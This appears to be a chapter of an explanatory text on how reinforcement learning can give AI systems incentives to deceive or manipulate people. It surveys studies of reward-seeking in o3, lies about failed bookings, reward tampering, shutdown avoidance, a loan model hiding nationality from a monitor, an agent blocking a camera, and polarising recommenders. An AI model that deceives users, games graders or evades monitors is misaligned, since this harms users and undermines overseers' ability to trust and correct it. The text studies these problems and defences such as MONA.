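Training may have left the assistant with a habit, a tendency to produce a certain kind of reply when certain cues appear. It may have left it with a goal, such as having satisfied customers, that influencing beliefs helps to achieve. Or it may have made the assistant reward-seeking, so that it chooses whatever it expects to score well. In all three cases the assistant would falsely say "booked" during training, but the three would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

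| New situation | Habit of announcing success after errors | Goal of satisfied customers | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool fails and the customer rates the chat | Writes "refunded" if the error looks familiar | Writes "refunded" if that will satisfy the customer | Writes "refunded" if it expects a good rating |
| The booking tool fails, and the assistant knows that a grader will read the log | Still writes "booked" | Still writes "booked" | Admits the failure |
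| An auditor asks whether the assistant misleads customers | Has no particular tendency to lie | May lie, if the truth would lead to changes that customers dislike | Gives the answer it expects the auditor to reward |

A habit can be narrow or broad. The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red had a habit tied to a cue that would be irrelevant elsewhere. A habit of telling people what they seem to want to hear would apply to almost any conversation. A real network could also contain a mixture of all three.

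### Testing what a system is after

We can't tell from an incentive alone which of these a system has learned, but *The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes a test of intention that may help. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

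Researchers can guarantee an outcome for a trained system and see whether its behaviour changes. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which in the usual version is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end, so getting the coin wasn't enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course, although both agents had been rewarded for reaching coins.

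Developers could similarly test the booking assistant by convincing it that a particular chat will receive a rating of 0.9 whatever it writes. If it now admits the failed call, it was probably lying to get the rating. If it still lies, they could guarantee that the customer will be satisfied. An assistant that writes "booked" out of simple habit would keep doing so in both cases.

The test can mislead when the change also affects something else. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user. It seems more likely that GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the danger more obvious.

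Intention requires the same kind of causal path as an instrumental control incentive, but the path only has to exist in the agent's model of the world. So even if developers stop a user's beliefs from affecting the reward, the system could still try to change those beliefs because its model predicts that doing so will increase its reward.

### Gaming a score without wanting it

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tests often enough that people asked Turner whether his 2022 essay had been wrong. He replied that the cheating was specification gaming, whereas the essay was about systems that pursue reward for its own sake and might, for example, overwrite the program that calculates it.

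A model's written reasoning doesn't prove that it mainly wants reward, either. If it writes that an action will bring a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating claims about AI systems from its training data. It may also want the reward as a means to something else. Turner thinks researchers need better tests of what a model mainly wants.

Turner did withdraw his earlier argument that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before the system had a concept of reward. Language models learn that concept in pretraining. If a model's reasoning sometimes considers what will be rewarded, and this leads to a high score, training can strengthen that reasoning like any other habit. Pretraining may also teach models that clever AI systems are supposed to seek reward. Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than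 he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

In his test for a true reward optimiser, a system chooses between getting more reward without doing the task and completing the task for no extra reward. To pass, it must choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, which can include deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

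Falsely reporting "booked" deceives the person who assigns the reward, so the booking assistant meets the last condition. But it could easily fail the test, because if it lies after tool errors and works honestly everywhere else, it won't choose reward over the task across varied situations. An assistant can therefore manipulate every customer whose booking fails without being a reward-seeker, so evidence that models don't seek reward does little to rule out this kind of manipulation.

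One reader of Turner's reply suggested an intermediate possibility, that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to have the goal to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. The reader said that these models sometimes pursue this goal in strange new ways that training never rewarded, but doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

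Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards, which is a weaker form of reward-seeking than Turner's. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents implied that an automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other's implied that these preferences were swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate behaviour they had read about.

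Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3, both from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
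|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A fixed desire to finish tasks can't explain the late version's results, because such a desire would have produced broken promises in both conditions. Loyalty to the developers can't explain them either, since the late version did the opposite of what it believed the leadership wanted. A similar gap appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

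The 9% figure comes fairly close to part of Turner's test. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the task undone, although it also believed that the leadership wanted it finished. But an honest model might keep a promise anyway, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. The model also did not try to alter the grader. In a broader set of tests about coding style, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew on average during training, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

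If these results hold up, a reward-seeking model will be honest as long as it believes honesty earns reward. During training, it may be indistinguishable from a model that does what its developers intend. Adding more situations to the training data won't necessarily expose it, because it can work out what the grader rewards in those too.

Specification gaming and reward-seeking may also be less separate in practice than in Turner's definitions. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat on tests. In a simple test of coding style, the original model's choices shifted by 33 percentage points on average when it believed the grader preferred one style over another, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5. Learning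 to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

### What a learned goal would imply

If training gives a system a goal, we may be able to predict something about its behavior in new situations without knowing what the goal is. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves such a result for an agent that can avoid being shut down. The proof starts from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited during training. In CoinRun, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the coin is always at the end of the level during training.

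They then assume that the agent learns one goal from this set, and that each goal is equally likely. In a new situation, one action shuts the agent down, and the others lead to states that it never saw in training. The agent can keep returning to some of these states.

Suppose that one goal compatible with the training data gives being shut down a value of 5 and each visit to a certain room a value of 2. The agent can return to the room often enough that its visits are worth 4 in total, after discounting, so it prefers shutdown. If the two values are swapped, the visits are worth 10 in total and shutdown is worth 2, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal fits the training data equally well, because the data included neither shutdown nor the room.

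If n such states are worth more than one visit, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that don't. The share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least

n / (n + 1)

or 90% if there are nine such states. Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, which include non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. They leave it to future work to find out how often these hold.

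A parallel result for manipulation would need a similar imbalance between honesty and lying. Suppose an honest message lets a system choose among h final outcomes, a false message lets it choose among m others, and the values of all the outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution. The probability that reaching the best outcome requires sending the false message is then m / (m + h). This is 90% if honesty leads only to shutdown and lying leaves nine outcomes open, but 50% if both leave nine open, in which case the argument gives no reason to expect a lie.

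So the result carries over most directly when an informed observer would stop the system. If an honest report of failed bookings would make the airline switch the assistant off, misleading the airline is a way to avoid shutdown. But a customer who learns about a failed call usually just books another way, so lying to the customer doesn't help with most goals, although it does help with the goal of getting a high rating.

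The assumption about unfamiliar states is also harder to defend for a chatbot. Refund conversations resemble booking conversations in many ways, so earlier training may rule out many of the goals that would favour lying. Training could also produce a dislike of lying itself, which a goal defined only by final outcomes would not include. And the network might not learn a goal at all. If the assistant has learned only a habit, counting the goals compatible with its training won't help predict how it will handle refunds.

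In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) questions how much arguments of this kind can predict, even about agents that have goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and asks what an agent with unknown goals would choose. Some options clearly offer more power than others, but many can't be ranked by power.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can either rule out one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 11/12 for the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 prefers the second option, which has an expected value of 1/4, compared with 1/9 for the first. We can't predict which option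 an agent will probably choose without knowing something about its goals.

It is easier to rank survival above shutdown than to rank lying above honesty, because an agent that keeps running can often do nothing and get whatever shutdown would have brought. A system that lies can't always get what honesty would have achieved. For example, a customer who discovers that a confirmation was false may not believe the system's next message, even if it is true.

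Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. An assistant that deceives one customer about a flight does not come close to gaining such power. He thinks that where even powerful agents face rivals and large risks, the general usefulness of power may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

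### How far learned gaming spreads

Experiments on language models show that gaming carries over to new tasks, but unevenly. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles also cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems. They cheated less often on the harder set, probably because cheating was harder there. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models generally cheated more as the games became harder. The two findings are compatible if difficulty makes cheating more attractive but sometimes also harder to do. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating in the games but did not eliminate it, and describing the opponent differently made little difference.

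These cases involve cheating on tests and games, but a model that learns to cheat a program may also become more likely to mislead or flatter a person. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer in both directions. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. This method uses the model to find weaknesses in a reward, so ordinary training may produce less transfer.

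The same experiments give some reason to doubt that a single tendency to game rewards causes both behaviours, because they look rather different inside the model. A detector trained to recognise sycophancy was fairly good at recognising answers that gamed a preference for length, and vice versa. Detection transferred much less well between either of these and gamed code, where it was often only slightly better than chance.

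Williams and colleagues found that models that had learned to mislead people easily did so on new topics within the same environment, and sometimes in other environments, where they misled people in different ways. For example, the model trained on action-advice consistently lied about bookings when placed in the booking environment, although its training had contained no failed bookings to lie about.

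Yet scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed. After therapy training in which only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. This looks more like a set of habits that certain cues can trigger than a general aim of pleasing people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, calls reward hacking "highly generalizable", which describes the coding results better than these results.

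Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable. They then had it write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. With the gameable users, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to their well-being, sometimes misreading the facts to do so, and only rarely stated an openly harmful motive. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who invent justifications for what they already want to do.

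The model mostly wrote about helping, which counts against reward-seeking if its reasoning is taken at face value. But written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, and the researchers used an extreme prompt to get explanations that weren't vague. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied were more explicit, reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. A monitor that checks only for mentions of reward could therefore catch some models and miss others that behave just as badly.

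The actions that training rewards don't by themselves determine what a model will do in other situations. That may also depend on how the model interprets those actions. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on overt reward hacking led to misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learns to hack, but is less likely to learn that it should defy what people want.

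The most distant generalization that researchers have tested is from flattery to tampering with the reward itself. Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude on a sequence of increasingly serious kinds of gaming, starting with sycophancy, and then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Williams and colleagues point out that tampering was very rare even with this carefully designed sequence, and Turner counts that rarity in favour of his prediction.

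Even a rare lie can matter if training continues. If habits learned elsewhere make the booking assistant lie once in a few thousand failed calls, a large training run will sample the lie and can reward it. Transfer can therefore supply the first examples of lying that exploration alone would have missed.

Outside such experiments, the cause is usually harder to trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code during a cybersecurity test. The report doesn't compare the model before and after any stage of training, so readers can't tell from it whether training had rewarded similar deception, the model had generalised from other gaming, or the model had worked out the plan from the task alone.

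## How the training horizon hides or reveals the incentive

In most of the experiments so far, a misleading message was rewarded almost immediately, because the rating came soon after it. Influence can also take longer to earn a reward. An assistant might spend several messages building a user's trust, get slightly worse ratings for them, and earn better ratings only later. Whether training favours this depends on how much weight it gives to later rewards.

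Suppose a message lowers the reward by c now and raises it by b after k steps. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, so the message pays only if

γᵏb > c

In the earlier two-message example, reassuring the user lowered the first rating by 0.1 and raised the second by 0.3, so it increases the discounted total if γ is above 1/3. If the gain came ten messages later, γ would have to be above about 0.9. With γ at 0, no message that lowers the current rating can increase the total.

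An initial loss of reward is easier to justify when the later gain lasts longer. Bob, the man who became a conspiracy theorist, rated his first exposure −100 and each later one 100. With one later exposure, converting him can't raise the total discounted reward if γ is below 1. With two, it raises the total if γ is above about 0.62, and with an endless series it does so if γ is above 1/2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of wishes, whom the system can move irreversibly from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy changes the person once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss happens only once and the later gains eventually outweigh it.

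A system that falsely reports "booked" isn't penalized at first, so myopic training doesn't prevent the lie, but a longer horizon might. Suppose the lie gains 0.8 points now, but twenty steps later the customer complains from the airport and the system loses 2 points. The penalty outweighs the gain when 2γ²⁰ is more than 0.8, or when γ is above about 0.955. Clickbait similarly attracts clicks today but loses the user's trust later, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Lengthening the horizon can therefore discourage quick lies, but it also gives the system time to carry out manipulation that takes many steps, which a short horizon discourages.

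### Myopic learners that invested anyway

Krueger and colleagues found that setting γ to 0 doesn't always hide the incentive to invest, even though it should. In their reinforcement-learning test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each round against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
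| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above 1/2. Cooperation here stands for any action that gives up reward now for more later, including influencing somebody's beliefs. A myopic learner should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Developers normally use PBT to tune settings such as the learning rate. The rewards were the same and γ was still 0, but many learners cooperated. Cooperation was more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and when PBT copied learners more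 often.

One explanation is that PBT optimises over a longer horizon than the learners do. If it compares them every ten steps, a learner's score depends partly on what it did earlier in those ten steps. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector scores −1/2, so PBT copies the cooperator. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second learning algorithm that maximised the total reward over each interval. The learners still cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

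PBT also produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between past and present actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so it now gets the benefit of that earlier choice. Cooperators therefore have high scores, and PBT copies them, even though cooperating lowered their latest reward.

They illustrate this with five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 on the first step, while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over one of them. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because it replaced a cooperator. But the original defector is now playing against its own earlier defection, so it earns −1/2, the worst score of the five. PBT favors defecting only while there is recent cooperation to exploit.

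The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings. With γ at 0, the estimate in their test was just the action's average immediate reward. The learner chose the action with the higher estimate, apart from an occasional random choice. When such a learner defects several times in a row, only the first defection brings a reward of 1/2, and each later one brings −1/2. This lowers the average for defecting, so the learner may go back to cooperating.

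In three of the first five runs the paper presents, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those five, it failed to learn to defect in ten. But these failures depended on an artificial start, in which the researchers gave the learner one memory of a bad defection and set its previous action to cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The Q-learning result therefore shows that correlation can make myopic training fail, but gives little reason to expect this to happen often.

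In a second test, the learner's only task was to predict two numbers, both drawn at random around zero, so the best guess for each was 0. But if its guess for the second number was above 0.5, the first number would be exactly 0 on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but removes the first number's variance from the error on the next step. Ordinary training almost never led the learner to do this, but PBT with a large population often did.

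Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's own score relative to the others. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of only ten learners that PBT compared after every step, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

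Context swapping didn't work in the paper's simulation of a news recommender. Showing people an article made them more interested in similar ones and changed how likely they were to come back. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article each user would choose. With population-based training (PBT), its accuracy improved faster, but its audience and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, PBT caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%.

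Swapping recommenders between groups of users had little effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the groups diverge, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another. This is a serious limitation of swapping, since real users differ from the start. The simulation is also very crude, and its designers built in the changes in users' interests. The simulation is evidence that the choice of training method can increase such changes, but not that real recommenders cause them.

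### Recommenders that plan ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares two recommenders in simulation, one trained to maximise immediate engagement and the other to maximise engagement over a longer period. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available content could satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

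The researchers measured engagement by the users' preferences at the time. They also measured how much users would have valued the same recommendations if they had kept their original preferences, and if their preferences had developed under random recommendations. Finally, they trained two more recommenders on an objective that included all three measures.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
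|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, broader objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, broader objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got more engagement than the myopic one by pushing users strongly towards one set of preferences. Judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but much less, so showing people what they like now can change their preferences even if the objective ignores the future.

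The last two rows complicate the case against long horizons. When the objective penalised unwanted changes in preferences, the long-horizon recommender avoided them better than the myopic one because it could account for how its recommendations would affect users later. A long horizon therefore makes a system better at pursuing whatever the objective rewards, even when that means avoiding such changes. However, the researchers say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about real recommenders.

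Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a clearer case of investment. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click at the end counted almost as much as one at the start.

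For left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying which side they were on. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use this polarising strategy on centrists, whom it couldn't influence. It also used the strategy on partisan users whose preferences hadn't appeared in training.

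The investment condition helps explain the order. One user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses an average of 0.3 clicks. Suppose it also multiplies the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 1.1 (an invented figure), from 40% to 44%. The recommender then gains clicks overall only if it can show at least eight more left-wing articles, which is possible early in the session but not near the end. A recommender with γ = 0 has no incentive to make this investment, because it is trained to maximize only the immediate click.

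Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it earned a similar total reward. The trained recommender still learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it, so a method that finds the optimum may manipulate users for a very small gain. They chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the optimal policy, because the neural-network version used in industry might have settled on a harmless policy that was nearly as good. Their result therefore supports the argument from optimal policies more than it is evidence of what a typical training run would do.

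### Judging a plan before it plays out

Myopic training has an obvious cost, because many useful actions only pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the benefits of planning. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each action is likely to be in the future. Training then chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

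and ignores all later rewards. An assistant trained this way could learn to ask for travel dates because the overseer expects this to help. It would get no credit for a trick that pays off in some way the overseer didn't foresee. Path-specific objectives remove the incentive to act through chosen parts of the world, whereas MONA removes the incentive to act through the system's own future rewards.

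Farquhar and colleagues prove this using the instrumental control incentives described earlier. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, but a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about how good its plan is.

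In their most relevant experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised the model if the rewritten version referred to nationality.

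Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. When a Welsh applicant earned barely more than they spent, the summary presented their finances favourably, but it expressed concern about an English applicant with identical finances. The model could then use the tone to make its decision, and the monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while a model trained with MONA was unaffected. Hiding the nationality earns no reward in the first step, so MONA gave the model no incentive to learn it.

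In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't written. Farquhar and colleagues checked that the models tried such tricks during training under both methods, so MONA prevented the problem by withholding credit for them.

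A third experiment varied the horizon more gradually. An agent in a small grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the session when it detected this. With a long horizon, the agent used one box to block the camera so it could push both boxes into the hole. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it still did so over a range of horizons without blocking the camera.

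The method stops working if approval depends on what actually happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

Developers could try to prevent quick lies, such as a false "booked", by asking customers for their rating after they have been to the airport, or by showing raters a simulation of what would happen there. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed using simulation to reduce sycophancy. But a rating that depends on later events also rewards the assistant for influencing those events, including what the customer believes when giving the rating. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have overseers judge actions in advance and to use other methods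 against quick lies, which they think are usually easier to detect.

MONA doesn't address quick lies itself, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't solve sycophancy in single replies. Its protection also depends on what counts as a step. If an agent works for a week and then submits a report, the whole week could be one step, leaving plenty of room for manipulation. The researchers therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it would probably reduce performance and they think developers can still rely on better monitoring.

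### Training on longer conversations

There is much less evidence about long horizons in chatbots. The conversations in the main experiments by Williams and colleagues lasted only one or two steps. Therapy-talk and political-questions had one step, so the harmful behaviour there involved no investment. Action-advice came closer to an investment, because its better ratings came later in the conversation.

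Williams and colleagues also trained with horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. Training was unstable in these runs, and they concluded that their method wasn't good enough at optimising over several steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The ten-step runs don't support that prediction, but they also give little reason to think that the horizon matters less than the theory implies, since a method that can't learn strategies spanning many steps won't learn manipulative ones of that length.

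Training over whole conversations has since become more practical. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in which each action is a complete message and the model sees the entire conversation so far before choosing it. Another language model provided the reward by judging whether the trained model stayed in character. This made the model significantly more consistent than imitation or prompting did. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses a similar approach and warns that a model can easily game one part of its reward at the expense of another. For example, it can get a perfect score for covering a task by putting every detail into its first message, which sounds unnatural.

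Both papers train models to play the user, so they don't measure whether an assistant would learn to manipulate users. But they suggest that unstable training is less of an obstacle than it was for Williams and colleagues.

Simulated users may also be a poor guide to influence that builds slowly. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares conversations that models had with people and with simulated users. With people, sycophancy from either side encouraged it in the other. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. The simulated users were also far more sycophantic than real ones from their first reply onwards. An assistant that trained on them might therefore have little trust left to gain, and so never learn to build it. The same assistant could gain more by flattering real people over many messages.

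### Retraining on the same users

A company can also reward investment without training on long conversations. Suppose it has two versions of the booking assistant, one that asks for travel dates first and one that first reassures the user. It gives each version to a separate group of customers for a month and keeps the one with the higher total rating, which in the earlier example is the reassuring one. Unlike myopic training, this choice counts the later reward, much as PBT does. Selection between only two versions is weak, but its effects could add up over years of such comparisons.

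Repeated retraining can have a similar effect through correlation. Williams and colleagues point out that developers can repeatedly release a model and retrain it on its users' feedback. Suppose the assistant usually reassures some regular customers and usually asks others for their dates. The reassured customers come to trust it, which adds 0.2 to every rating they give. They now rate a reassuring message 0.6, while the others rate the question about dates 0.5. Every customer would have rated the question 0.1 higher than reassurance at that moment. But a developer who pools these ratings will train the assistant to reassure people more, because training credits the extra 0.2 to the latest message instead of the earlier messages that produced it.

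Asking the same customer to compare two replies would avoid this mistake, because the customer's trust would affect both ratings equally. The company could also use a form of context swapping, randomly assigning each customer to a different version every day so that no version benefited from the trust it had built. But customers may want an assistant that remembers them and behaves consistently. The best reply may also depend on what earlier versions have done to each customer, as in Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation.

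Retraining on new ratings can't be relied on to correct influence that has already succeeded. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on changing preferences, point out that the new ratings will reflect any preferences the system has already changed. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a new survey of his preferences will show that he wants more conspiracy theories.

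## How much manipulation depends on modelling the observer

The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained learned to polarise partisan users without any explicit account of what those users believed. Another system could find the same strategy by predicting how an article would change a reader's opinions and what the reader would then click on. To do this, it would need an observer model, which represents what the observer believes and how those beliefs will change. A system with a good enough observer model might not need trial and error to discover that manipulation works.

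### Learned tricks and planned ones

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) calls these two routes black-box and white-box manipulation. In black-box manipulation, a system learns how its target responds to different inputs, without knowing how the target makes decisions. This takes many interactions and typically assumes that the target doesn't adapt in the meantime. In white-box manipulation, the system uses some knowledge of how the target makes decisions.

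The booking assistant could come to lie by either route. If training has rewarded "booked" after failed calls, the assistant only needs to associate the error with that reply. A planner would instead predict the rating of each possible reply before sending one. It could learn from honest conversations that customers can't see the tool's output, usually believe confirmations, and give a rating of about 0.9 when they think they have a ticket. It could then work out that a false "booked" would get about 0.9, even if it had never sent one.

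The exploration objection is therefore much weaker for planners, which can tell a lie they never tried during training. Turner's narrowed claim doesn't cover planners.

To manipulate by planning, though, a system has to choose its messages by their predicted ratings, or by some other result that a false belief would help bring about, and training may not produce such a system. Its predictions may also be poor where it has no data. For example, a planner that had seen only honest confirmations wouldn't know how customers react when they catch a false one. Language models probably have less trouble with this, because human writing describes many lies and their consequences.

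A system can also lie without taking the observer into account. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, but the listener's beliefs don't affect the second toss. Shkolnikov suggests comparing useful falsehoods, such as denying a trade to protect the profit, with useless ones, such as confessing to a trade that never happened. A model that favours only the useful falsehood is probably responding to the advantage, although a habit learned in similar situations could produce the same pattern.

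### Beliefs about beliefs

Researchers can study planned deception with interactive POMDPs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the true state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, updates the probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected result. In an interactive POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about other agents, so it assigns probabilities to combinations of

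(state of the world, the other agent's aims and abilities, the other agent's beliefs).

The other agent may hold beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and this nesting can continue indefinitely, so modellers choose a depth at which to stop. An agent at depth −1 treats other agents as part of the environment. At depth 0, it assumes that others are at depth −1 and infers their goals from their actions. At depth 1, it assumes that others are at depth 0 and are inferring its goals, so it can choose its actions to influence what they conclude. An agent at any higher depth also assumes that others are one level below it.

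An agent at depth 1 or above can calculate what it would gain by changing a belief. Alon, Barnby and colleagues write the effect of its action on the other agent's next action as a product:

(effect on the other agent's belief) × (effect of that belief on its policy) × (effect of that policy on its next action).

If a customer can see the log, a false "booked" has little effect on their belief, so the whole product is close to zero.

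Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, used this framework to simulate a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it, losing a point for each step. The seller doesn't know how much the buyer values each fruit, but sees which one the buyer chose and how far away it was. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the distances and the prices.

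Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9 and the apple at 1, and the orange is 8 steps away and the apple 2. This example ignores the small amount of randomness in the simulated buyers' choices. A buyer at depth −1 takes the orange and gains 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges 8, so the buyer gains 1 more, for a total of 2. A buyer at depth 1 predicts the seller's response and takes the apple, losing 1. The seller then infers that the buyer probably prefers apples and prices the fruits about equally. The buyer gets the orange for about 5 and gains 4, for a total of 3.

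All the buyers in the simulation have the same reward function, which contains no bonus for deception, and none of them rehearses it. They differ only in how deeply they model the seller, so in this simulation the observer model causes the deception. Alon and colleagues point out that the ability to model others produces deception only when the agents want different things. When agents share a goal, the same ability more often leads them to reveal what they know.

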